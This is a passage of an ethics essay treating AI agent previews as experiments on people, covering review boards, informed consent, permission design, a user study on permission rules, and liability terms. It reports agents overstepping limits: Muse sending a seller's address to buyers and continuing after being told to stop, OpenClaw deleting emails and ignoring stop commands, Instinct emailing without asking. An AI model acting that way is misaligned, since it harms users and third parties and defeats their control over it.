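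Unlike Facebook, the team had gone through ethics review. According to Notebookcheck, the university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on general values, and the moderators accused the team of then switching to personalised arguments without the commission's approval. The commission formally warned the lead researcher and promised stronger review of future proposals, 9to5Mac reports. The team dropped the study.

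The harm extended beyond the people whose minds the AI changed. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked in a Bluesky post quoted by The Week whether members would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. The forum depends on that trust. An agent that answers enquiries about a bicycle is far less troubling, since it doesn't need to invent an identity or guess the buyer's politics. But people can lose trust in a marketplace in the same way, and customers can't avoid an agent they don't know about.

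### The A/B illusion

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks that people are often too suspicious of experiments. When Facebook announced changes to its research practices after the outcry, Meyer (2014) was glad that it would at least keep publishing some of its studies. Her more general argument is about A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives people one of two versions of something and compares the results.

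In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer discusses an example she and Christopher Chabris had used. A chief executive suspects that her employees would save more for retirement if she told them what colleagues their age were saving. Few people would object if she included this information in everyone's letter, or if she left it out of everyone's. If she sends each version to a random half of the staff, she finds out which letter works, and nobody receives a letter that she couldn't have sent to everyone. Yet people may be outraged to learn that she experimented on them. Meyer calls it an illusion to object to the test while accepting the untested policy.

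The argument is strong within the limits Meyer sets. The risk must be low, and the test must aim to find out how a product or policy affects the people subject to it. Researchers may go without consent only if asking for it would spoil the results, not merely because it is inconvenient. Meyer also supports independent review beforehand and an explanation to the subjects afterwards. She and her co-authors thought Facebook and Cornell should have provided both.

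Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, objected that some A/B tests may be harmless while others help a firm extract more money from its customers, and that people who get no notice can't tell which is which. Meyer replied that her argument does not cover such tests and does not leave the firm to judge the risk alone. This answers the objection in principle, but a firm can still appeal to her argument while judging the risk alone. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, raised the history of experiments on people without power. Meyer answered that vulnerable people have as much reason to fear an untested policy as a test of one.

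Another difficulty is that two policies can each be acceptable when applied to everyone, but not when some people get one and the rest get the other. An employer might pay all its cleaners £13 an hour or all of them £14, but a cleaner who gets £13 because of a coin toss has a complaint she would not otherwise have had. This difficulty matters little for letters about pensions, but it would matter more if a developer gave half its users weaker protection against prompt injection.

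The argument also assumes that the company is entitled to impose the untested policy. Meyer acknowledges that people should sometimes stop a practice instead of testing it, and that some innovations may need trials in small groups first, as new drugs do.

The A/B illusion does not justify an ordinary agent preview, because the preview has no comparison group. The developer gives the agent to everyone in the preview and watches what happens. In Meyer's terms this is A without B, the practice she thinks people accept too easily. A small first cohort does resemble the early trials she recommends, and a developer could add a comparison, for example by randomly assigning volunteers to two kinds of confirmation and counting the mistakes. It could ask those volunteers for consent, because knowing about the comparison would probably not spoil the results. But Meyer limits her argument to a company's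 continuing users and employees, as opposed to "transient passers-by". Her argument therefore does not cover the buyer, or Ben unless he uses the same agent.

### New technology as a social experiment

Some scholars argue that if an untested release is as risky as an experiment, people should treat it as one. The sociologists Krohn and Weyer argued in *Society as a Laboratory* (1994) that some hazards of new technologies appear only in use, so the research continues outside the laboratory and society shares its risks. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that companies that keep software in "continual beta" have come to depend on observing people as they use it, and that regulators should widen their definition of experimentation.

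The worry is that this makes everything an experiment, even a new canteen menu. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel avoids this problem by focusing on experimental technologies, those with so little operating experience that nobody can yet judge their risks and benefits well. Agents that work unsupervised across thousands of apps surely qualify. His *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) proposes sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment of this kind, derived from principles close to Belmont's. The table applies these conditions to a typical agent preview.

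| Van de Poel's condition | Does a typical preview meet it? |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Partly. Some failures appear only in real use, but narrower methods would reveal many others. |
| Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly. Developers watch for attacks, but can easily miss harm to outsiders. |
| Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Mostly. The developer controls the model and can change or withdraw it. |
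| Containment of risks | Partly. Confirmations and blocked sites help, but one mailbox holds many people's messages. |
| Deliberate expansion in stages | Often. Operator and the Chrome pilot began small, but Muse did not. |
| Flexibility, without lock-in | At first. Leaving is harder once people's work depends on the agent. |
| No damage to society's resilience | Probably, while the preview is small. |
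| Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Probably. Users save time, and later agents may be safer. |
| Clear division of responsibilities | Partly. One company runs the preview, but a recipient may not know which. |
| Informed subjects | For users, largely. For outsiders, no. |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Usually not, although OpenAI waited for regulatory approval before it offered dots in parts of Europe. |
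| Subjects' influence over the experiment | Slight for users, who can send feedback. Almost none for outsiders. |
| Ability to withdraw | For users, yes. Ben can't withdraw, and the buyer can do so only after the first message. |
| Protection for vulnerable subjects | Partly. Anthropic looked for pilot users without sensitive setups, but did not screen their correspondents. |
| Fair distribution of risks and benefits | Doubtful. Ana gets a chore done, and Ben gets only risk. |
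| Reversible harm, or compensation | Partly. A user can restore some deleted files, but nobody can take back a message after someone has read it. |

A preview does best on conditions that the developer can meet by itself, such as starting small and being able to stop, and worst on those that involve people who never joined. Demanding all sixteen conditions of every product would be too strict, and a small preview with little access to other people's data could reasonably fall short on several. But giving a user like Ana more choice doesn't make up for the lack of choice given to a third party like Ben.

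Joost Mollen, who also works on the ethics of technology at Delft, argues in *Prototype Ethics* (2025) that real-world tests need ethical guidelines and independent oversight, but that consent and the right to withdraw are often impossible to uphold without severely altering the test. This is partly because researchers in an open environment can't easily identify the people they affect. Ben is hard to identify in advance because the agent may find his messages only halfway through a task. The buyer is easier to identify because the agent has to know where to send its reply, and it could say in that reply that it is an agent.

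In *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* (2024), Mary Gray argues that the Belmont principles are too individualistic. They deal with a researcher and a participant, but AI research can affect whole groups, and she wants those groups to have a say in it. For an agent preview, that might mean consulting marketplaces and booking services before the agent starts to use them. This is much more practical than asking everyone who has ever written to a user.

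### What a review board would add

A review board and a company's internal launch review differ mainly in who takes part and who can refuse approval. A board under the Common Rule has at least five members, including at least one whose concerns are mainly nonscientific and at least one who has no other connection with the institution. Members may not take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can require changes or reject a study, and the institution's officials can't overrule a rejection.

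The board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits, and that the choice of subjects is fair. It must also check the consent process, in which researchers may not ask subjects to waive their legal rights. It reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can stop a study after unexpected serious harm. Its procedures must ensure prompt reports of unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others", so it might hear of Ben's leak even if he did not count as a subject.

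An internal review may well be technically better, since OpenAI's staff know far more about prompt injection than most university boards do. But when OpenAI judged that the remaining weaknesses in dots were acceptable, it was judging its own product, which it had commercial reasons to launch. Meyer makes the same point about academic researchers. Review boards exist largely because even honest people can't assess their own projects impartially.

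The case against extending such boards to products is serious. Meyer, who favours independent review, concedes that boards sometimes block or delay valuable research and sometimes approve bad research. Boards also almost never monitor researchers after approval, though they have the power to. The Zurich study is a good example of this, if the moderators' account is right. For these reasons, Meyer does not want companies simply to copy the university model.

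Developers change agents so often that an institutional review board could not sensibly review every change. Under the Common Rule, researchers must wait for approval before they change a study, except to remove an apparent immediate hazard to subjects. A developer could use this exception to block a new attack at once, but might have to wait weeks to make a routine improvement.

A board could instead review only the steps that expose new people or create new kinds of risk, such as the first connection to email or the move from 1,000 invited users to all subscribers. The developer could make other changes without the board's approval. Whether such a board would prevent enough harm to justify the delay is an empirical question. To answer it, Meyer suggested trying several designs for corporate boards in different companies and comparing them with each other and with companies that have none,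 though she did not expect anyone to do it.

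## What informed consent would require of a user

Ana chose to join the preview, whereas Facebook's users didn't know they were being experimented on, but it is less clear whether she gave informed consent. The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, so Ana should know the risks, understand them and be free to refuse. For agents, it is also especially important that her agreement be specific enough to cover what the agent actually does, and that she be able to withdraw it.

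Ana also agrees to things at several points. At sign-up, she accepts the terms and learns that the agent is unfinished. When she connects her email account, she decides which data the agent can reach and what it may do there. When the agent stops to ask, she approves or refuses a single action. At sign-up, she can't know what she will ask the agent to do in three months, and when she connects her email, she may be thinking of train tickets rather than bicycles. Approving a single action is the most specific kind of consent, but it depends on what the screen shows her. If the agent asks only "Reply to the buyer?", Ana's yes is not consent to sending the buyer a thread about Ben's health. If it shows her the thread first, she can decide whether to send it, but she still can't consent for Ben.

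### Disclosing a risk that the developer does not know

Meta warns that Muse can still "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). The warning is true, but users can't tell from it how careful to be, because it applies equally to a stranger at their door and to the disappointing playlist a reviewer describes in Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*.

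A more useful disclosure would list the kinds of mistake the agent makes, how often it made them in tests, and which ones the user could not reverse. Developers already have much of this information. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described the risk of the agent typing personal information into an online form without the user expecting it. But a system card is a long technical document that presumably few users open. OpenAI could put three or four of its findings on the screen where people connect their mailboxes.

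A developer can't disclose every risk, however, because it releases a preview partly to find out what goes wrong. If informed consent requires knowing all the risks, nobody can give informed consent to a preview.

The usual reply is that people can knowingly accept uncertainty. Someone who buys an old car without an inspection knows that something may be wrong with it, though not what, and pays less for that reason. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug are in a similar position. This reply seems right, provided that the user knows roughly how bad things could get. If the agent can only read Ana's calendar, she doesn't need to know the probability of every fault. If it has her mailbox, a browser and her payment card, the range of possible losses is much wider, and she needs to know that.

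The developer must also tell users what it does know. Suppose it believes that a serious mistake happens somewhere between once in 1,000 tasks and once in 100,000. If it tells Ana this range, she can decide as if the rate were once in 1,000, which she couldn't do if she knew only that mistakes are possible. By accepting uncertainty, she accepts the risk of faults that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but not of faults that the developer could have found with another week of testing.

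Developers would need to renew users' consent as they learn more about the risks. The Common Rule similarly requires researchers, where appropriate, to promise to tell subjects about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. Developers should also renew consent when the product changes. For example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with its memory switched off so that attackers could not extract what it remembered, and said that it might revisit this decision. If OpenAI switched memory on, existing users would not yet have consented to the risks it adds.

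### Matt Robb and "allow always"

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including a keyboard for CA$15. He knew that he was trying something unproven. He told the Associated Press, in an interview the Los Angeles Times carried, that he went into it "like a guinea pig".

A buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse replied at once, agreed on a price and sent him Robb's home address. Usman came that evening with his wife and daughter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's original report. Robb did not know anyone was coming. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which takes its times from Robb's screenshots, Usman arrived at about 9:15 and received an automatic reply at 9:27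 that read, "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse later apologised in Robb's name.

Robb first told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup point but had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. After speaking to Meta, he said that he had allowed it. According to Engadget, he explained that Muse had created a template that included the address, and that he had chosen "allow always" rather than "allow one time". He had assumed that the agent would still check with him before giving anyone the address, but it sent the message to "everyone that gave me an offer".

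Meta's response came partly from David Singleton, an executive who contacted Robb. According to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, which retells the Guardian's report, Singleton said that in similar complaints Meta had reviewed, Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Meta did acknowledge a separate error, in which Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less for another item than the minimum he had set.

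If Robb's later explanation is right, Muse shared the address because he had permitted it to. He had willingly accepted some uncertainty about a new product, but Meta already knew what the "allow always" setting did, even though Robb didn't. A general willingness to take unknown risks doesn't amount to consent to a risk that the company knows about and the user has misunderstood.

The words don't specify what the user is always allowing, though Meta could argue with some justification that they are plain and that an adult should read them. Robb could reasonably have thought he was allowing replies to questions about a keyboard. A clearer question would have been "Send your home address to anyone who makes an offer, without asking you first?", which he could hardly have misread.

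Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc., was similarly surprised to discover that Muse's Mac app had copied his text messages, although he thought he had explicitly denied it access. Singleton replied that message syncing is opt-in, implying that Aten had chosen it. Another Meta spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that a user would have to enable both the Mac's "Full Disk Access" and a separate connector for messages. Aten was certain that he had granted no such permission, but argued that the design would be bad even if he had clicked on something without realising it. What happened is still disputed. On 2 October Apple announced new controls for Macs because agents were gaining broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding", though it named no particular agent.

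Robb and Aten are only two users, and their stories spread because they were alarming. But both write about technology for a living, so most users probably understand these settings no better. A developer could test this by asking users, when they connect an account, what the agent will do if a buyer asks where to collect the item. If many people answer incorrectly, the request for permission is defective, even if they then approve it.

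### Standing permissions and tired users

A standing permission, which lets an agent repeat an action without asking again, often covers much more than the user had in mind. Robb was thinking about one sale, but his choice let Muse send his address to everyone who made an offer. According to Politis, when Robb asked Muse about this, it replied that he had entered the address as a pickup point and had separately approved automatic replies, and that it had wrongly treated the two together as permission to send the address. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but there is a real danger that two reasonable permissions can combine into one the user would have refused.

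According to Axios, Meta says users can grant narrower permissions by separating permission to read from permission to make changes, and by limiting either to a particular task, service, transaction or period. Robb needed only to let Muse give his address to one buyer, for one evening, after he had accepted the price.

The agent could instead ask the user every time, but this leads to approval fatigue, the reflexive approval that worried Meta's executives. Suppose an agent asks 30 times a day and one request in 1,000 would do harm. The user meets a harmful request about once a month, after roughly 1,000 harmless ones. By then she has learned that yes is nearly always the right answer, and the harmful request looks much like the others.

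Meta tries to avoid this with Sentinel, a system separate from Muse that allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised, but needs approval for more sensitive ones. This reduces the number of requests, but also makes the user's protection depend on what Meta counts as sensitive or already authorised.

### When users write the rules

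Another approach is to let users write general rules in advance, so they can think carefully once instead of hurriedly 30 times a day. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026. The analysis covers 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in a scripted day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the agent's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach, and included buying travel insurance for $12, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

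One group approved or refused every action. For another group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and sent ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants. Before the day began, people in the third group set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions that fell outside these categories ran automatically.

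| | User decides every action | AI model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved, when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the action and the order of events, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with AI review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time. Participants in all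 three groups felt similarly in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that she is protected.

The rules gave people little protection, mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Only 15 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action in the private-information category was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, although they had no way of knowing what would come up that day.

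Yan first assigned participants to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. This weakens the comparison, because 19 of that group's 35 members were not randomly assigned and may have differed from everyone else. The late recruits probably did not create the result, since the gaps were wider in the original sample of 94 people, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. But only 16 people in that sample were in the rules group, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

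The approval rates warrant more caution because people in the rules group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that category. The rates therefore exclude those who had chosen "never", and the people who remained may have been more permissive. That difference can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

The study doesn't show approval fatigue either. The people with the most requests approved the smallest share of the overreach, and about two minutes of decisions is too short to wear anyone out. Some approvals may also have been good decisions. An agent that offers travel insurance has gone beyond its task, but the user may want the insurance. In the group that decided every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight. No participant had real money or mail at stake,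 so approval logs from agents such as Muse or dots would be better evidence of what users do.

The main lesson for informed consent is that "ask" only postpones a decision. Yan suggests that developers show users examples of the requests a rule would produce. An agent could also propose narrower rules based on the user's past decisions. If Ana kept approving messages to her sister, the agent could offer to send those automatically and still ask about anyone new. A rule like that would have made Muse check with Robb before giving his address to Usman.

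### Who is free to refuse

Ana joined the preview voluntarily, and she could sell the bicycle herself. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love the help but doesn't trust any commercially available agent with his email or banking details. He loses little more than some convenience by refusing.

Consumers are under some pressure to grant permissions, because an agent usually becomes more useful as it gains access to more accounts. Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* describes this process with Instinct, an invitation-only assistant from the start-up Spear Street Technology. As the agent succeeds at one task, the user gives it another, and it asks for more permissions. The user may never consider everything she has granted. Still, people can decline some of these requests. The Engadget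 reviewer connected Muse to only two accounts outside Meta, OpenTable and Spotify, and was fairly impressed with what it could do. The pressure doesn't make a consumer's consent involuntary, but a developer that refused to run its agent without full access to a mailbox would be giving people a worse choice than necessary.

Employees are in a different position. Suppose that Carla works at a travel agency, and her manager accepts an agent's terms, switches it on for all the staff, and connects it to the office chat and the shared mailbox. (Dots can work in Slack and Microsoft Teams, so this is realistic.) Carla can avoid giving the agent tasks, but it still reads what she writes to her colleagues, and she may worry that objecting would harm her prospects. If her job requires her to approve the agent's bookings, her approvals don't show that she accepts the risk.

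Nobody thinks an employer needs each clerk's informed consent to introduce a new booking system, and the manager may well be entitled to switch the agent on. The justification then has to be the employer's authority over work tools and a reasonable level of risk. Neither the employer nor the developer can claim Carla's consent unless she was free to decline without penalty. In any case, they should keep the agent out of her personal accounts, since an employer's authority over work tools doesn't extend to her private mail.

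### What a user can take back

A participant in research under the Common Rule can leave at any time without penalty. A user who wants to leave an agent preview may need to take separate steps to stop the agent, revoke its access, delete the data it has stored and undo its actions. She can easily take one of these steps and believe she has taken them all.

A user would need to know that the agent may not stop when told to. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email and told it to ask before it did anything, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. It began deleting her messages without asking and did not stop when she told it to. Robb had a similar problem with Muse. He told it to check with him before it agreed to any pickup, and it said it would, NDTV Profit reports.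 He also told it to stop giving out his address, but it gave the address to five more people when some friends tested it for him, according to Politis.

A model can misinterpret an instruction given in a conversation, so a stop control is more reliable if separate software enforces it. For example, on sensitive sites such as email and banking, ChatGPT agent's Watch Mode pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

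Revoking an agent's access to an account stops it from collecting more data, but it may keep what it already has. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected the agent Instinct from her Google account at 11 a.m. one day in August 2026. At 2 p.m. it sent her a summary of her email. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* explains that Instinct had kept copies of earlier messages so that it could search them. The last stored message predated the disconnection, and nothing confirmed that the agent could still reach the account, so the disconnection seems to have worked. But Vo had reasonably expected it to do more. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

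Disconnecting a service may not delete the data an agent already has from it, and the rules for deletion can be complicated. Under Instinct's privacy policy of 17 November 2026, as Al Bayan describes it, the company says that if a user disconnects Google Workspace, it stops using and keeping the data it got directly from there, unless the law requires otherwise. If she disconnects another service, Instinct receives no new data from it but may keep what it already has, and she must ask separately for deletion. With dots, a user can switch off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received.

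Training makes deletion harder still. According to OKDIARIO's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp*, Instinct can train its models on much of a user's information unless she opts out, and opting out applies only from then on. The company may keep using models it has already trained on her information. It excludes Google Workspace data from training. The test is invitation-only, but Al Bayan cites a report that Instinct had more than 100,000 users by mid-September.

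Many of an agent's actions can't be undone. Katie Jacobs Stanton, who founded the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported in August that Instinct had sent an email from her account without asking her first. The email was harmless, but she lost trust in Instinct and disconnected her mailbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* reports that Spear Street later said it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions. Those changes may help other users, but they can't undo the email sent from Stanton's account.

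For actions that a user can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That would work for an agent that moves files or changes a calendar. It would not have been enough for Robb's sale, because he could easily have missed the countdown, and Usman would then have had Robb's address for good. An agent should not send a home address until the user has seen who will receive it and has agreed.

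## What warnings and terms of service can and cannot do

When Ana accepted the preview's terms at sign-up, she acknowledged that the agent makes mistakes. She probably also agreed to other terms, which may limit what she can claim from the developer and require her to pay its legal costs. A single notice can describe a risk, advise precautions, deny warranties, cap damages and require the user to cover the developer's losses (an indemnity). The description and advice can help Ana avoid a loss, but the other terms only determine who pays for it.

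### Five functions in one document

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, combine all five. Anthropic describes the risk by telling users that the agent's actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended", and advises them as a precaution not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. This is good advice for a written answer but hard to follow when the agent acts. If Ana checks the agent's action only after it has sent Ben's thread to the buyer, she can confirm the mistake but can't prevent it.

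A warranty is a binding promise about what a product is or does. Anthropic gives consumers no warranty. In its *Business Terms* as of June 2026, OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, but not that they will be error free or secure, or that it will correct defects. The argument for previews depends on developers correcting the faults they find. OpenAI evidently corrects many of them, but a customer would generally have no claim under this contract if it left one uncorrected.

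Anthropic's consumer terms exclude liability for all damages, as far as the law allows, including foreseeable damage and damage caused by negligence. In case that exclusion fails, they also cap Anthropic's total liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. If Ana paid $20 a month for an agent under the same terms and it mistakenly spent $2,000 of her money, she could recover at most $120.

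The indemnity has no such limit. The user agrees to cover Anthropic's losses and legal fees from any claim related to her use of the service or its actions, with no exception for claims that arise from Anthropic's own mistake. If Ben sued the developer over the leak and won $50,000, the clause, read literally, would let the developer recover all of it from Ana. A court might well refuse to read the clause so broadly, though Ana might not know that when she received the demand. American courts usually require very clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence.

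### Less protection for previews

Businesses get milder terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, cap both sides' liability at twelve months' fees. The customer must indemnify Anthropic only against claims about the customer's data or about prohibited uses, except to the extent that Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct or violation of law caused the claim. Prohibited uses include breaches of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which has guidelines for agents.

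Business customers lose much of their contractual protection when the product is a preview. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* warn them that beta and preview services may not be suitable for production use. Anthropic accepts no obligation to indemnify customers for using these services, and caps its liability at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. A company that had spent $60,000 over the year could claim up to $60,000 if a finished product failed, but only $1,000 if a preview failed.

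There is a reasonable defence of limiting a developer's liability for a preview. A developer can't easily estimate the losses from a new product, and a customer who wants more protection can wait for the finished version. If every preview carried full liability, developers might offer fewer of them. But a developer that expects to learn from a preview's failures benefits from them in a way the customer doesn't, which is a reason for it to bear more of the resulting losses.

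Meta's terms go further in some respects. The National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes Meta's warning that AI features "may make mistakes", followed by a clause that makes business customers "solely responsible" for the risks. Meta's separate Business AI Terms also require businesses to indemnify Meta against claims that arise from their use of its Business Agents, which answer customers' enquiries on services such as WhatsApp.

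| Terms | Who is responsible | Limit on the developer's liability | Claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers (October 2025) | The user, for all inputs and actions | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Any related to the user's use of the service or its actions |
| Anthropic, businesses (November 2026) | The customer, for judging whether outputs suit its purpose | Twelve months' fees | Those about the customer's data or prohibited uses |
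| Anthropic, business previews (November 2026) | The customer, for its use of the preview and reliance on it | Twelve months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less | The same as for other business services |
| OpenAI, businesses (June 2026) | The customer alone, for all use of outputs | Twelve months' fees, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Those about the customer's inputs, its own applications or prohibited uses |
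| Meta, businesses (October 2026) | The customer alone, for all risks of AI features | No liability for lost profits or indirect losses | Those arising from its use of Business Agents |

Google's terms include an indemnity clause addressed to business users, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of contract terms. Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* reports that Microsoft makes users responsible for how they use the outputs of Copilot, its AI assistant, and does not guarantee their accuracy. Loyal Agents, a project that compared the terms of four consumer AI products, found that all four left the risk with the user and that paying for a subscription made no material difference.

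Large companies can sometimes negotiate better terms. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) notes that suppliers usually disclaim responsibility for accuracy and reliability unless the customer negotiates hard. Mark Khater, who heads a strategy centre at the University of Cambridge, told Barry that businesses should ask for an accuracy warranty suited to their use, partial cover for losses from serious errors, and continuing disclosure of known problems. He was advising institutions with the buying power of a bank, whereas Ana can only accept the terms or do without the agent.

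### Users who are "solely responsible"

Moltbook is a social network where people's AI agents post and talk to each other. AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that the site's original rules made agents responsible for what they posted and expected people only to monitor them. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and within days new terms made users "solely responsible" for their agents and for "any actions or omissions" of those agents.

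The old rule was useless to anyone an agent harmed, because an agent has no money and can't be sued. Under the new rule, there is at least a person to hold responsible. The new rule is also fairly easy to defend for a platform like Moltbook, which hosts agents that users set up and run themselves. If an agent insults another member, it is more natural to blame the user who chose and instructed it than the host.

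Meta's Commercial Terms apply similar wording to AI features that Meta itself builds and controls. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (9 November 2026) described a major provider whose "updated Commercial Terms" make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The law firm didn't name the provider, but it was almost certainly Meta, given the terms' title and wording, and the date. It isn't clear when the terms will apply everywhere. Meta postponed them from 30 October to 20 November and said they could be delayed again, according to The Rio Times' *What Meta's New Terms Actually Say*. Courts in Oslo and São Paulo also suspended some or all of the terms for the publishers' groups that had sued, though those disputes concerned Meta's use of journalism, not its agents' mistakes.

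The National Law Review describes a Business Agent that misstates a shop's refund policy. The shop may have to answer the customer's complaint and also pay for Meta's defence, although it can't inspect or retrain the model. The shop does bear some responsibility, because it chose to use the agent and may have given it an out-of-date policy. A rule that made Meta pay for everything would also make careful shops subsidise careless ones. These are good reasons to hold shops responsible for their own choices, but not to hold them "solely" responsible when the error is in the model.

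### Why researchers may not ask for a waiver

Researchers bound by the Common Rule could not put most of these clauses in a consent form. Section 46.116 prohibits language through which subjects "waive or appear to waive" their legal rights. It also prohibits language that releases, or appears to release, the investigator, sponsor or institution from liability for negligence. Anthropic's consumer exclusion would clearly break this rule because it explicitly includes negligence. OpenAI's business cap would probably break it too, because it removes part of the customer's claim for ordinary negligence.

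Anthropic acknowledges in its consumer terms that some or all of its limits on liability may not apply to users in some places. That is honest, but a user can't tell which limits apply to her without a lawyer, and she may drop a good claim because she believes she signed it away. The Common Rule prevents this in human-subjects research by banning consent language that waives or appears to waive a subject's legal rights, whether or not a court would enforce it.

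The ban on waiving negligence claims exists because people who accept unforeseeable risks don't thereby accept carelessness. A volunteer in a drug trial doesn't agree to let a nurse give her ten times the intended dose, and she can't check the dose herself. If she could sign away her claim for negligence, the researchers would also have less reason to be careful. The ban doesn't guarantee her compensation. For studies with more than minimal risk, the Common Rule requires American researchers to explain whether compensation is available, but it doesn't require them to provide it.

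Much of this carries over to previews, since Ana can't inspect the model or know which tests the developer skipped. On the other hand, people often buy cheap services with limited liability, and a mistaken food order is much less serious than a drug overdose. Ana also gets a useful service in return, while some research subjects get nothing. So it seems acceptable for a preview's terms to cap the developer's liability for faults that reasonable care would not have prevented, but not for faults caused by negligence, at least when the user is a consumer who can't negotiate.

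Developers sometimes ask businesses to release them from legal claims. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* describes a release in the terms of a service that shows businesses how their websites appear in ChatGPT. Lawyers thought the original terms might make businesses give up claims over content they had published before signing up. OpenAI said it had not meant to cover those claims and revised the terms on 18 November 2026, hours after Digiday first contacted it. The narrower release covers claims arising from a business's own AI agent, including the use of customer data with it.

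### When courts may refuse to enforce the terms

A company can write a clause that no court will enforce. In the European Union, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 protects consumers from standard terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance at their expense. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses nearly the same test. British businesses also can't exclude liability to consumers for death or injury that their negligence causes, or escape the duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. An unlimited indemnity from a consumer to a company that caps its own liability at $100 looks vulnerable under these rules. (Anthropic has a separate version of its consumer terms for Europe, so the American clauses serve only as an illustration here.)

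European law treats a specific warning differently from a blanket disclaimer. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a business may supply software that falls short of the usual standard if it tells the consumer about the particular shortcoming and the consumer expressly and separately accepts it. A warning that the agent may make mistakes is probably too vague to meet this requirement. It might be specific enough to warn that the agent may forward an entire email thread when a buyer asks a question, but a seller who read that would presumably refuse to let the agent answer buyers.

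In the United States, courts can strike down an unconscionable term, usually one that a party had no real chance to negotiate and that is also unreasonably one-sided. Ana had no chance to negotiate, but that is true of most consumer contracts, and courts often enforce caps on ordinary losses from software. A California case shows what may lead a court to refuse enforcement. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a research hospital made a patient sign before admitting him. He needed treatment, was under the hospital's control and could not pay extra for protection against negligence. Ana can't buy such protection either, but she needs an agent far less than he needed a hospital, though her employer might leave her less choice about using one.

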